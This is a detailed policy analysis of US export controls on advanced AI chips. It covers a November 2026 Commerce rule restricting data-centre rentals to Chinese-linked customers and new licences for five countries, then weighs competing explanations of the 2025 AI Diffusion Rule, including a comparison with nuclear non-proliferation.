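BIS answered on 16 November 2026 with a 132-page regulation called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a parent company from China or another embargoed country. This threshold is about 750 H100 equivalents, or roughly 200 GB300s.

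The limit applies only to the chips that restricted customers use, so a data centre can have any number of chips for other customers. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 to Chinese companies without triggering the licence requirement. But BIS counts all restricted customers together, so if ten Chinese firms each rented 100 H100s in the same building, the total would be 15.8 million TPP and the operator's suppliers would need a licence.

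BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's cluster over four connected buildings. Unconnected data centres apparently still count separately, so Chinese companies can still rent several small clusters. They could run models on these, but would find it hard to combine them for one large training run.

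The limit is very low for a control on training. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. BIS wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. That aim does not require a limit on running models, but the same chips can train and run them, and a data-centre operator may not know which a customer is doing, so a limit on total computing power is easier to check than a limit on training alone.

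#### How a service becomes an export

BIS has authority over goods, software and technology, but a data centre in Johor that rents out computing power exports none of these. BIS therefore treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of those chips. For example, a Malaysian operator might have bought 2,000 H100s in 2025, when it needed no licence, and rented them all to Malaysian companies. If it switches 800 of them to a Chinese customer in December 2026, BIS regards the switch as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs authorisation even though the chips have not moved.

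The control also covers intermediaries between the data centre and the Chinese user. According to Holland & Knight, a seller needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai, a seller with reason to know this would therefore need a licence, just as if the client had rented the chips itself.

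Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are, including any that Chinese owners indirectly control. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the operator cannot answer. WilmerHale, Holland & Knight and Legal 500 say the seller is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. A&O Shearman and The National Law Review (2026) say it is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead. In either case, a seller that ships without an answer takes a serious legal risk.

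BIS exempted computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content. Sellers must report the arrangement. The exemption could help a Chinese shopping or video company, but it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so the company could not also train a chatbot on the same cluster.

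#### A wider ban for fewer customers

The 2025 rule was looser towards China in this respect, since it set no fixed limit on how many chips a validated company could rent to a Chinese bank to run a model. Since November 2026, the company's suppliers have needed a licence if such a bank uses more than 750 H100 equivalents in one data centre. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that it is less than half of what a single buyer could import each year under the 2025 exception for small orders.

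The new control is much looser for other countries. It sets no limit on the chips that an Indian or Brazilian company can rent, even to train the largest models, unless that company is working for another company with an embargoed parent. BIS dropped the Biden administration's attempt to keep the largest training runs inside 19 places and focused on a group of countries that both administrations distrusted.

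The data-centre control does not exempt American operators, so Microsoft's data centres in Malaysia face the same limit on Chinese customers as a local company's. A data centre in Virginia apparently does not, because the licence requirement covers only chips that go abroad or change use there. If that reading is right, Chinese companies can still rent more computing power from data centres in the United States than from those in Malaysia, though American operators would have good reason to expect trouble if they accepted the business.

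BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500 takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but the regulation does not list the factors officials will weigh. So a Chinese customer could have more than 750 H100 equivalents with permission, just as the January 2026 rule let approved Chinese buyers have H200s.

### Licences for six countries

The other main change affects ordinary buyers. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where a buyer needs a licence for advanced chips, whoever its customers are, bringing the total to about 45. BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

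The public evidence for that reason is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, contrary to what the company had declared. The Megaspeed case does not explain the choice of Brazil, but developers in both Brazil and Malaysia had planned data centres many times larger than the 2025 cap. Large sites also make diversion easier to conceal, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

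A buyer in one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, does not need a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The seller must instead send BIS a monthly report that lists the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The effect on a company that wants to build in Malaysia depends on where the company is based. An American cloud company can now place as many chips there as it likes, provided its supplier meets the reporting requirements. In 2025 it would have had to keep at least half its computing power at home and no more than 7% in Malaysia. A French cloud company could have built there in 2025 under universal status, on nearly the same terms as its American rival. Now it needs a licence, and officials will judge each application without any presumption in its favour. A Malaysian company no longer has a published allocation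 to count on, but it has no cap either.

The headquarters test in the 2025 rule favoured companies from 19 places, while the November rule's test for these five countries favours only American companies. The risk of diversion can justify part of the difference, because the United States can prosecute an American parent more easily than a French one. But in January 2025 BIS had judged French companies safe enough to run large data centres abroad under a single authorisation, and it gave no sign in 2026 that their conduct had worsened.

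Small buyers in the five countries are also worse off than they would have been in 2025. A university in São Paulo could have imported up to 1,700 chips a year under the exception for small orders. BIS has removed that exception, and The National Law Review reports that most other licence exceptions do not apply. The university would now need a licence to import even one chip above the control threshold.

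In deciding applications for the five, BIS will consider the effect on American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. The last two criteria are close to the condition on diversion that the 18 partners had to meet in 2025. A country can apparently still improve its position by cooperating, but BIS has not offered a larger allocation in return. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by putting entities there on its trade blacklist.

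#### The Emirates and the older groups

BIS treats the Emirates better than the five. Most chip shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and none is needed if the recipient and every end user are on a published list of approved entities. Holland & Knight describes this as a new requirement, while Legal 500 and A&O Shearman present it as a continuation of the favourable terms BIS gave the Emirates in July. The second description seems better because the July change also applied only to named entities. Approval does not exempt an Emirati company from the data-centre control, so G42 would still need authorisation to rent a large cluster to a Chinese firm.

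The countries that have needed licences since 2023 also get a presumption of approval, apart from those under an arms embargo. BIS therefore starts out more favourable to a buyer in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan than to one in Singapore. Officials may have written this as a temporary measure for places where they had found smuggling routes, but as a ranking of partners it makes even less sense than the one in 2025.

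#### Who can design chips

BIS also tightened its controls on factories that make advanced chips for other companies. It already presumed that certain advanced chips were for data centres unless the manufacturer could show otherwise, and it has now removed some of the ways a manufacturer could do so. A factory needs a licence to send such a chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised".

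Holland & Knight points out that chip designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain favoured country groups cannot become authorised. Israel, which has many chip designers, is outside those groups. An Israeli company without approved status could therefore find its chips held up at a factory in Taiwan, even if its customers are American. The 2025 rule had limited how many chips Israel could buy, but the new provision may be more serious for the country because it affects whether Israeli companies can get their own designs made.

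### The dispute over authority

BIS described the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls". WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access to chips. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company challenging the November rule could ask why BIS had wanted Congress to grant an authority that it now claimed to have already.

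BIS's best answer is that it is regulating the chips, not the service. Every exporter needs to know the end use of its goods, and the regulations have long restricted chips for particular uses, such as military intelligence. That answer works well for new shipments, but less well for a data centre that already has its chips and a Chinese customer. BIS told such operators to obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, or by about mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

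Since 2023 sellers have needed a licence to export chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS wrote that this requirement had always covered more than the company receiving the chips. It said the requirement also applied when a Chinese company bought chips through someone else or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It added that companies that had read the requirement more narrowly should report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

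On that reading, some rentals that BIS's older advice had seemed to allow were always illegal. Companies can object that they relied on published guidance about cloud services. BIS can reply that the guidance covered the provider's service but not the original sale of the chips. A court might accept both points and still have to decide whether a seller in 2024 should have known that a Chinese tenant would fill most of the building.

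BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, citing the 2018 act. The Biden administration had also used an interim final rule, but it gave exporters 120 days to comply. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, with 30 more days for shipments already on their way. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

#### Why it came in November

A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. On 12 November The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics.

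President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department responded that Commerce had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

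These events explain the rule's speed better than its content. Officials had already been preparing a rule on remote access, and the worry behind it predated the scandal. But the choice of countries and the very low threshold may reflect that week's political pressure, especially as the Treasury and the National Security Council did the drafting. A department that had to defend its record on Malaysia and Singapore was unlikely to leave either off the list.

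### Reactions in Malaysia and China

Malaysia has the most to lose. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment, more than a third of all approved investment. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders were reassessing projects in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and that the projects at risk were those dependent on demand from Chinese firms.

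The bank CIMB estimated that in its worst case the restrictions would cut Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank assumed that data centres would be disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction would be postponed. The national loss is modest for an economy growing at about 5%, but an operator with mostly Chinese tenants would suffer much heavier losses.

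The government did not defend those tenants. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said "we will comply", and stressed that the large cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and use their computing power mainly for themselves. The exclusion for American companies protects many of these cloud companies. As in 2025, Malaysia can most easily have a lot of computing power if American companies own it.

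Compliance will be difficult for smaller operators. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that officials planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally explained its requirements. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that many operators rent out only the building, power and cooling. They may not know who ultimately uses the computers inside, and confidentiality agreements stop most operators from disclosing what they know. Under the November rule, a seller that cannot get this information may have to stop supplying the operator.

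Malaysia had already begun to regulate advanced American chips itself. In July 2026 it added requirements for exporting and transshipping them, and it planned to make data centres declare chips subject to American controls. In 2025 BIS had hoped to obtain such measures by offering governments a higher cap. The threat of losing access seems to have produced them at least as fast, although Malaysia also faced smuggling allegations.

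China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures in response. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction also applied to the 2025 rule, but the November rule goes further in one way. A Malaysian company now needs American permission to accept a customer for equipment it already owns.

### What survived of the 2025 rule

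BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule's text but deliberately kept two provisions. One is the licence exception for manufacturers. The other applies American law to foreign-made advanced chips anywhere in the world, even after a company builds them into a foreign-made server.

The table uses "revived" where BIS dropped a 2025 provision but put a similar idea into the November rule.

| Feature of the AI Diffusion Rule | Outcome | Position since 19 November 2026 |
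|---|---|---|
| Three country tiers | Dropped | Separate lists for embargoed countries, older groups of concern, the Emirates and the five new countries |
| Licence requirement for the whole world | Dropped | Licences by destination for about 45 countries |
| Country allocation of about 50,000 H100 equivalents | Dropped | No published cap for the second tier |
| Exception for small orders | Dropped | A university in Brazil needs a licence; one in Portugal does not |
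| Universal and national validated status for data centres | Dropped | An older general programme for validated buyers remains |
| American companies with universal status keep half their computing power at home | Dropped | No minimum |
| Control on closed model weights (4E091) | Dropped | No replacement in the November rule |
| American control over foreign-made advanced chips, wherever they go | Kept | Applies worldwide |
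| Exception for making and storing chips | Kept | Available for the five new countries in some circumstances |
| Licences for companies with a Chinese or other embargoed parent, wherever they are | Kept (the requirement dates from 2023) | Now also affects what they can rent |
| Easier terms for companies with a trusted headquarters | Revived for American companies only | No licence needed in the five new countries if the seller reports |
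| Licences for countries outside the older groups of concern | Revived for five countries | Case-by-case review |
| Limits on renting out computing power | Revived in a different form | Covers running models as well as training them, but only for customers linked to embargoed countries |
| A country's record on diversion as a test of its access | Revived | A factor in licence decisions for the five new countries |

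## Competing explanations of the rule's purpose

Lawyers, researchers and critics have explained the AI Diffusion Rule in five ways: as a barrier against China, as a way to keep the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries, as a way to bind other countries to American cloud companies and standards, as a bargaining lever, and as a late compromise with no single purpose. Each explanation implies something about what BIS would have written if it were true, so readers can check it against the rule's text.

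The rule's best-known provision, its cap on chip exports to second-tier countries, is consistent with all of the competing explanations. It limits what smugglers can collect, keeps very large clusters out of those countries, pushes customers towards American cloud companies and gives Washington something to trade. Testing the explanations therefore requires provisions that make sense under some of them but not others.

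### Keeping chips and models from China

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, opened its public comment on the rule by citing America's "strategic rivalry with China". If BIS mainly wanted to stop China from getting chips and stealing model weights, we would expect it to have been strictest with the countries and buyers through which chips were leaking. We would also expect it to have required everyone who held controlled weights or large numbers of chips to secure them. It would have had no reason to care how American companies divided their chips between the United States and Norway.

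The security conditions fit this explanation well. So does the harsh treatment of model weights, because BIS reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible. BIS even described the presumption of denial as a way to make officials examine every application with a "consistent level of scrutiny".

The uniform cap fits less well, since Portugal and Singapore got the same number. Harithas thinks BIS knew it could not police every site, so it tried to reduce the number of chips in circulation and leave less surplus that could reach China. That would explain why the cap ignored local risk, but the cap was too loose to achieve this. The full allocations of just 11 countries, if smuggled to China, would have matched the lower estimate of all the AI computing power there in early 2025.

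Officials who cared only about diversion could have tightened the existing licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies without capping whole countries. Crowell & Moring points out that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. In guidance on smuggling, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had already extended its controls to other countries because Chinese operations were obtaining chips through transshipment or using them in foreign data centres.

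The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also explains the first tier by rivalry with China, describing its members as allies that had explicitly aligned with US policy towards China. Lithuania doesn't fit this explanation. It let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021 and suffered Chinese trade retaliation for it, but BIS put it in the second tier. Harithas suggests that BIS also required a country's export enforcement to match America's. Lithuania might have failed that test, but BIS published nothing that would settle whether it did.

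The risk of diversion cannot explain why American companies with universal status had to keep half their computing power in the United States, because BIS considered exports to first-tier countries low-risk.

### Keeping the largest training sites close to home

A month before the rule came out, Winter-Levy (2024) described three strategies Washington could adopt in *The AI Export Dilemma*. One, which he called a strategy of control, would stop cutting-edge AI from spreading beyond "a small club of U.S. allies". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published the paper, he counted the Five Eyes countries as certain members.

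In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) similarly calls the rule an attempt to steer the spread of AI. It argues that controlling computing power is the most promising way to direct AI power towards America and its allies and away from adversaries. This account leaves out most second-tier countries, which are neither allies nor adversaries. The law firm Jenner & Block lists extending "US and allied dominance in AI infrastructure" as one of several aims, and cites the 75% requirement as evidence.

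BIS did what officials with this aim would have done. It used the 12-month lag to limit the size of clusters, the location limits to fix the share of computing power that companies could place elsewhere, and the restrictions on training to keep the biggest training runs in a few countries. It also exempted small orders.

The same explanation fits the 50% requirement only in a narrower form, in which the United States came ahead of its allies, because no other first-tier country had the same guarantee.

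BIS stopped well short of Winter-Levy's strategy of control, however. A Polish company could have held 320,000 H100 equivalents in Poland by 2027, and anyone could have published a model's weights. BIS even wrote that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. The rule would have delayed the spread of the leading technology and kept a majority of the hardware close to home, which is a milder aim than keeping the technology inside a club.

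### Tying other countries to American cloud companies and standards

The White House wanted to ensure that American technology "undergirds global AI use". SemiAnalysis offers a commercial version of the same idea in its charge of regulatory capture. Harithas also considers whether Washington sought long-term control over the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to applications, though he thinks the rule was too heavy-handed to achieve it.

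The rule's design is hard to reconcile with the view that officials mainly wanted foreign dependence on American clouds. For that purpose, it would have made sense to give American companies an easy route abroad, obstruct local competitors and let the Americans build as much as they liked. Universal status provided the easy route, but BIS offered it to French and Japanese companies on nearly the same terms. BIS also limited every holder to 7% of its chips in any one second-tier country, so Microsoft, for example, would have faced a cap in Malaysia.

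National status fits this explanation just as poorly, because it let local companies grow larger in their own country than an American rival with a million chips could. In the preamble, BIS argued for letting foreign companies have large quantities of chips or the models themselves because they might find useful applications "that U.S. firms alone will not". That argument is hard to reconcile with a goal of having everyone rent from Americans.

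The part about standards is more plausible, because the rule would have spread American requirements much further than American ownership. A Polish company with national status would have owned its chips but run its data centres under American rules on security, suppliers and staff. Governments that wanted a higher cap would also have had to align their export controls with American ones.

Harithas also expected the rule to loosen some of these ties. A model trained on controlled chips fell under American export law unless its developer published the weights, so companies in the second tier had a reason to publish. He feared this would push them towards open models, where Chinese developers were the most active, and that some countries would jointly build a modest AI industry that did not depend on Washington.

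### A lever for security commitments

In the week before Commerce dropped the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed "leverage for country-to-country deals" among the issues tied to its repeal. Jenner & Block expected the Trump administration to seek the same leverage from any replacement, in both trade and security talks.

A rule meant to give the United States bargaining power would set a limit that hurts, offer a way to raise it and leave officials room to negotiate. The empty list in paragraph (b) of the supplement makes sense only if this was the purpose, since BIS had no other reason to print a heading with no countries under it. The worldwide licence requirement also fits, because the United States had obtained commitments from the Emirates in 2024, when it already controlled chip sales there through licences, and the rule gave it the same control over chip sales to Malaysia, India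 and Brazil.

But the reward BIS offered was small, since even a doubled allocation would have covered only about a twentieth of what developers were building in Malaysia. National status was worth much more, and BIS reserved the right to ask for government assurances before granting it, so the main bargaining would probably have been over national status.

The rule also gave countries no way to move into the first tier, which governments such as Poland's would have wanted most. Officials who saw the rule mainly as a bargaining tool are unlikely to have left out their best offer. The Trump administration's Gulf agreements show how useful control over chips can be in a negotiation, but they are poor evidence of what Biden officials planned. The Biden administration asked governments for security commitments, while the Trump administration also asked for investment.

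### A late compromise among agencies

CNAS's *Lawfare Daily* (2025), a summary of a podcast discussion, calls the rule a "fourth-quarter effort", a sporting term for a last-minute push. Gibson Dunn describes a more orderly process, writing that the rule came out in the closing days of the administration but was "the product of a broad interagency process". Jenner & Block lists several motives, including Chinese evasion and the ambitions of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, without choosing among them. These accounts are compatible with the rule having had no main purpose, though none of them states this outright.

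BIS says it worked for a year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. National security and foreign policy specialists studied what would happen if the most advanced models spread around the world, and technical experts advised on how to control them.

The published text shows clear signs of haste. BIS numbered two items (6) in its list of the rule's main parts, and elsewhere it printed "more than" twice in a row. It estimated that a rule covering every country would bring about 800 extra submissions, or roughly five for each second-tier country. Either BIS expected a few large companies to do nearly all the trade, or it did not have time to work out how much paperwork the rule would require.

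The likeliest signs of disagreement within the government are the places where BIS gives two answers to the same question, as it does on how it would review first-tier applications for model weights. Two departments may have wanted different things, or a drafter working in haste may have missed a change.

The table sets the other four explanations against provisions that help to separate them.

| Provision | Stopping diversion | Keeping training sites close | Tying others to US clouds | Bargaining lever |
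|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each second-tier country | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Half of computing power kept in the United States | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | No bearing |
| At most 7% in one second-tier country | Partly | Fits | Does not fit | No bearing |
| Small orders without a licence | Does not fit | Fits | No bearing | No bearing |
| National status for local companies | Partly | Partly | Does not fit | Fits |
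| Higher cap for government assurances | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| No control on published weights | Does not fit | Does not fit | No bearing | No bearing |

No single aim explains every part of the rule, but keeping training sites close to home explains the most, and it is the only aim that accounts for both the share limits and the exemption for small orders. The view that the rule was a compromise between departments, with no main aim, is hard to disprove because every provision that fits poorly with an aim can count as evidence for it. It also cannot account for the consistency of the numbers. BIS derived the whole schedule for national status from one forecast of how fast leading clusters would grow, which would be unusual in a text assembled from rival demands. A settled main aim with other departments' concerns added to it seems more likely than no aim at all.

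Clifford Chance, another law firm, noted in February 2025 that the rule appeared to have bipartisan support and that the Biden administration said it had consulted the incoming administration. But the officials who had to enforce the rule did not consider themselves party to any compromise.

### The comparison with nuclear technology

American nuclear policy is a precedent for letting other countries use a technology while withholding the means to make it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States adds its own terms when it exports reactors and fuel. In a 2009 agreement, for example, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its own soil.

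The comparison with nuclear controls works well for model weights. A bank in Lisbon could use a leading model through an American company, much as a country can run a reactor on imported fuel, but it could not hold the weights. The comparison is weaker for chips, since BIS let companies from second-tier countries own them in large numbers if they accepted security conditions and reported twice a year. Washington was also more willing to share AI with its closest partners than it has been to share nuclear weapons technology. It shares nuclear weapon designs with Britain, but BIS would have let companies from 18 places hold the weights of the most advanced closed models.

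NATO has a military version of the same arrangement. American nuclear bombs are widely believed to be stored under American guard in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, and allied pilots train to deliver them. BIS put four of these countries in the first tier but put Türkiye in the second, which capped the number of AI chips it could buy on ordinary terms. Since Türkiye was trusted to host American nuclear weapons, BIS was evidently not ranking countries by military trust alone.

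Other differences matter more to the countries receiving the technology. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaty, in which the five recognised nuclear powers committed to pursue disarmament. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule alone and made no comparable commitment. Access to AI is also easier to cut off. A company can switch off access to a model in minutes, whereas a power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives a country time to find another fuel supplier.

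One difference favours the rule, because the nuclear powers never intended enrichment to become freely available, whereas BIS expected closed weights to become exportable once published models had caught up with them. Published models have kept improving. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced an open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and British and American government testers found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country without American weights can increasingly make do with weights from elsewhere, an option with no real equivalent in nuclear policy.

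### Whether the rule entrenched a computing divide

The Diplomat argued that the rule implied "a new, two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominated the rest, because AI was becoming the main source of economic and military power. It also said the rule was unlikely to work and might backfire.

Much of that divide existed before January 2025 and would have grown without any rule. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Most governments never had a budget on the scale of the leaders' spending. Even if a country had matched that spending in 2025 and then held its budget steady, at that rate the leaders would be spending 8 to 43 times as much by 2028.

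The criticism applies better to the rule's effect on the few countries that could have narrowed the gap, such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states. The rule would have put their otherwise temporary lag under another government's control. Harithas argues that people accept an unequal order more readily when they believe they could rise within it.

Defenders reply that equal sharing was never an option, and that the realistic alternatives were uncontrolled sales or something close to a ban. CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could allow stockpiling and smuggling. BIS rejected a ban in the rule's preamble, writing that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless validated companies outside the United States had large numbers of chips or the models themselves. Uncontrolled sales would not have led to equal sharing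 either, because the largest American companies could outbid almost every government for scarce chips.

The reply is convincing if the alternative to the rule is a ban, which Winter-Levy's strategy of control would have approached, but less so if the alternative is uncontrolled sales. Before the rule, a buyer in Portugal or India could order as many chips as it could pay for, and it could do so again after the withdrawal, so uncontrolled sales were the better deal for those countries. Defenders can say that this freedom put American security at risk, but that defends the cap as a protection for the United States, not as the best terms the second tier could have had.

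Others suggested intermediate options. For example, Microsoft proposed dropping only the country caps, and OpenAI wanted to enlarge the first tier. CNAS itself reported "substantial concern among international partners" and asked officials to make any revised rule simple enough to enforce.

Narrowing the divide would also have required more than permitting sales. BIS cited the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and wrote that validated status would support global development, but it set aside no chips, money or training for poorer countries. Export regulations are not suited to providing such aid, so its absence is weak evidence of what Biden officials wanted from other programmes. But the rule's claim to share AI's benefits depended on what companies chose to sell.

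### From chips in 2025 to far more powerful AI

The rule is worth studying for people interested in how governments might share much more powerful AI, because BIS wrote it with growth in mind. BIS expected leading developers, by the end of the decade, to build clusters "many times larger than those that exist today" and to train models with many times more operations than any yet released. It saw the greatest danger at the "constantly advancing frontier". On the day of publication, the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as setting terms for a market that would produce "the world's most powerful technological systems".

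On this evidence, BIS had in mind a general pattern in which a small group would train and store the newest models, other people would use them through that group's services, and the weights would spread later. Nothing in BIS's reasoning limits the pattern to the models of 2025.

Other statements point the other way. BIS set no chip limits after 2027, promised yearly reviews, exempted open weights only "for now" and said it would consider other measures of a model's power as they became available. BIS never mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in the preamble. The harms it describes come mostly from people misusing models to make weapons, attack computers or watch citizens. The nearest exception is a quotation from Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked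 protections. The rule also doesn't address who would receive the income if AI did most paid work, a question officials would have had to consider if they had thought hard about sharing such a technology.

Harithas raises the possibility that officials privately expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years and judged it worth offending second-tier countries to keep control until then. The three-year schedule would fit this explanation. But BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards for storing model weights. Officials who expected artificial general intelligence that soon would probably not have allowed a year's delay in the protection they cared about most.

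The effect of the 12-month lag also depends on how fast AI develops. If the largest sites grow two and a half times a year, a company that is a year behind has 40% of the leader's computing power and can still do a great deal of useful work, so the lag would be a modest precaution. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, a year's lead could keep widening until nobody could close it, and the lag would then be a permanent exclusion. BIS explained the lag as a way to reduce the risks of proliferation, and nothing it published suggests it had considered that the lead might become permanent.

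The division of chips would also be a poor guide to the later division of AI capability if computing power stopped being the main constraint. Caputo argues that governments have relied on the scale of training because it lets them monitor developers and exclude some. If progress comes from other methods, he expects many more companies to be able to produce leading models.

The government's actions in June 2026 are a more direct test, though they came from a different administration and concerned one developer for a short time. When officials decided that two Anthropic models were too capable to leave uncontrolled, they restricted use itself, "without regard to alliances", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it. This departed from the 2025 pattern of letting nearly everyone use models but only friendly countries possess them. The Diffusion Rule may therefore be a fair guide to how Washington would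 share models whose risks it finds tolerable, but a poor guide to how it would treat models it considers dangerous.
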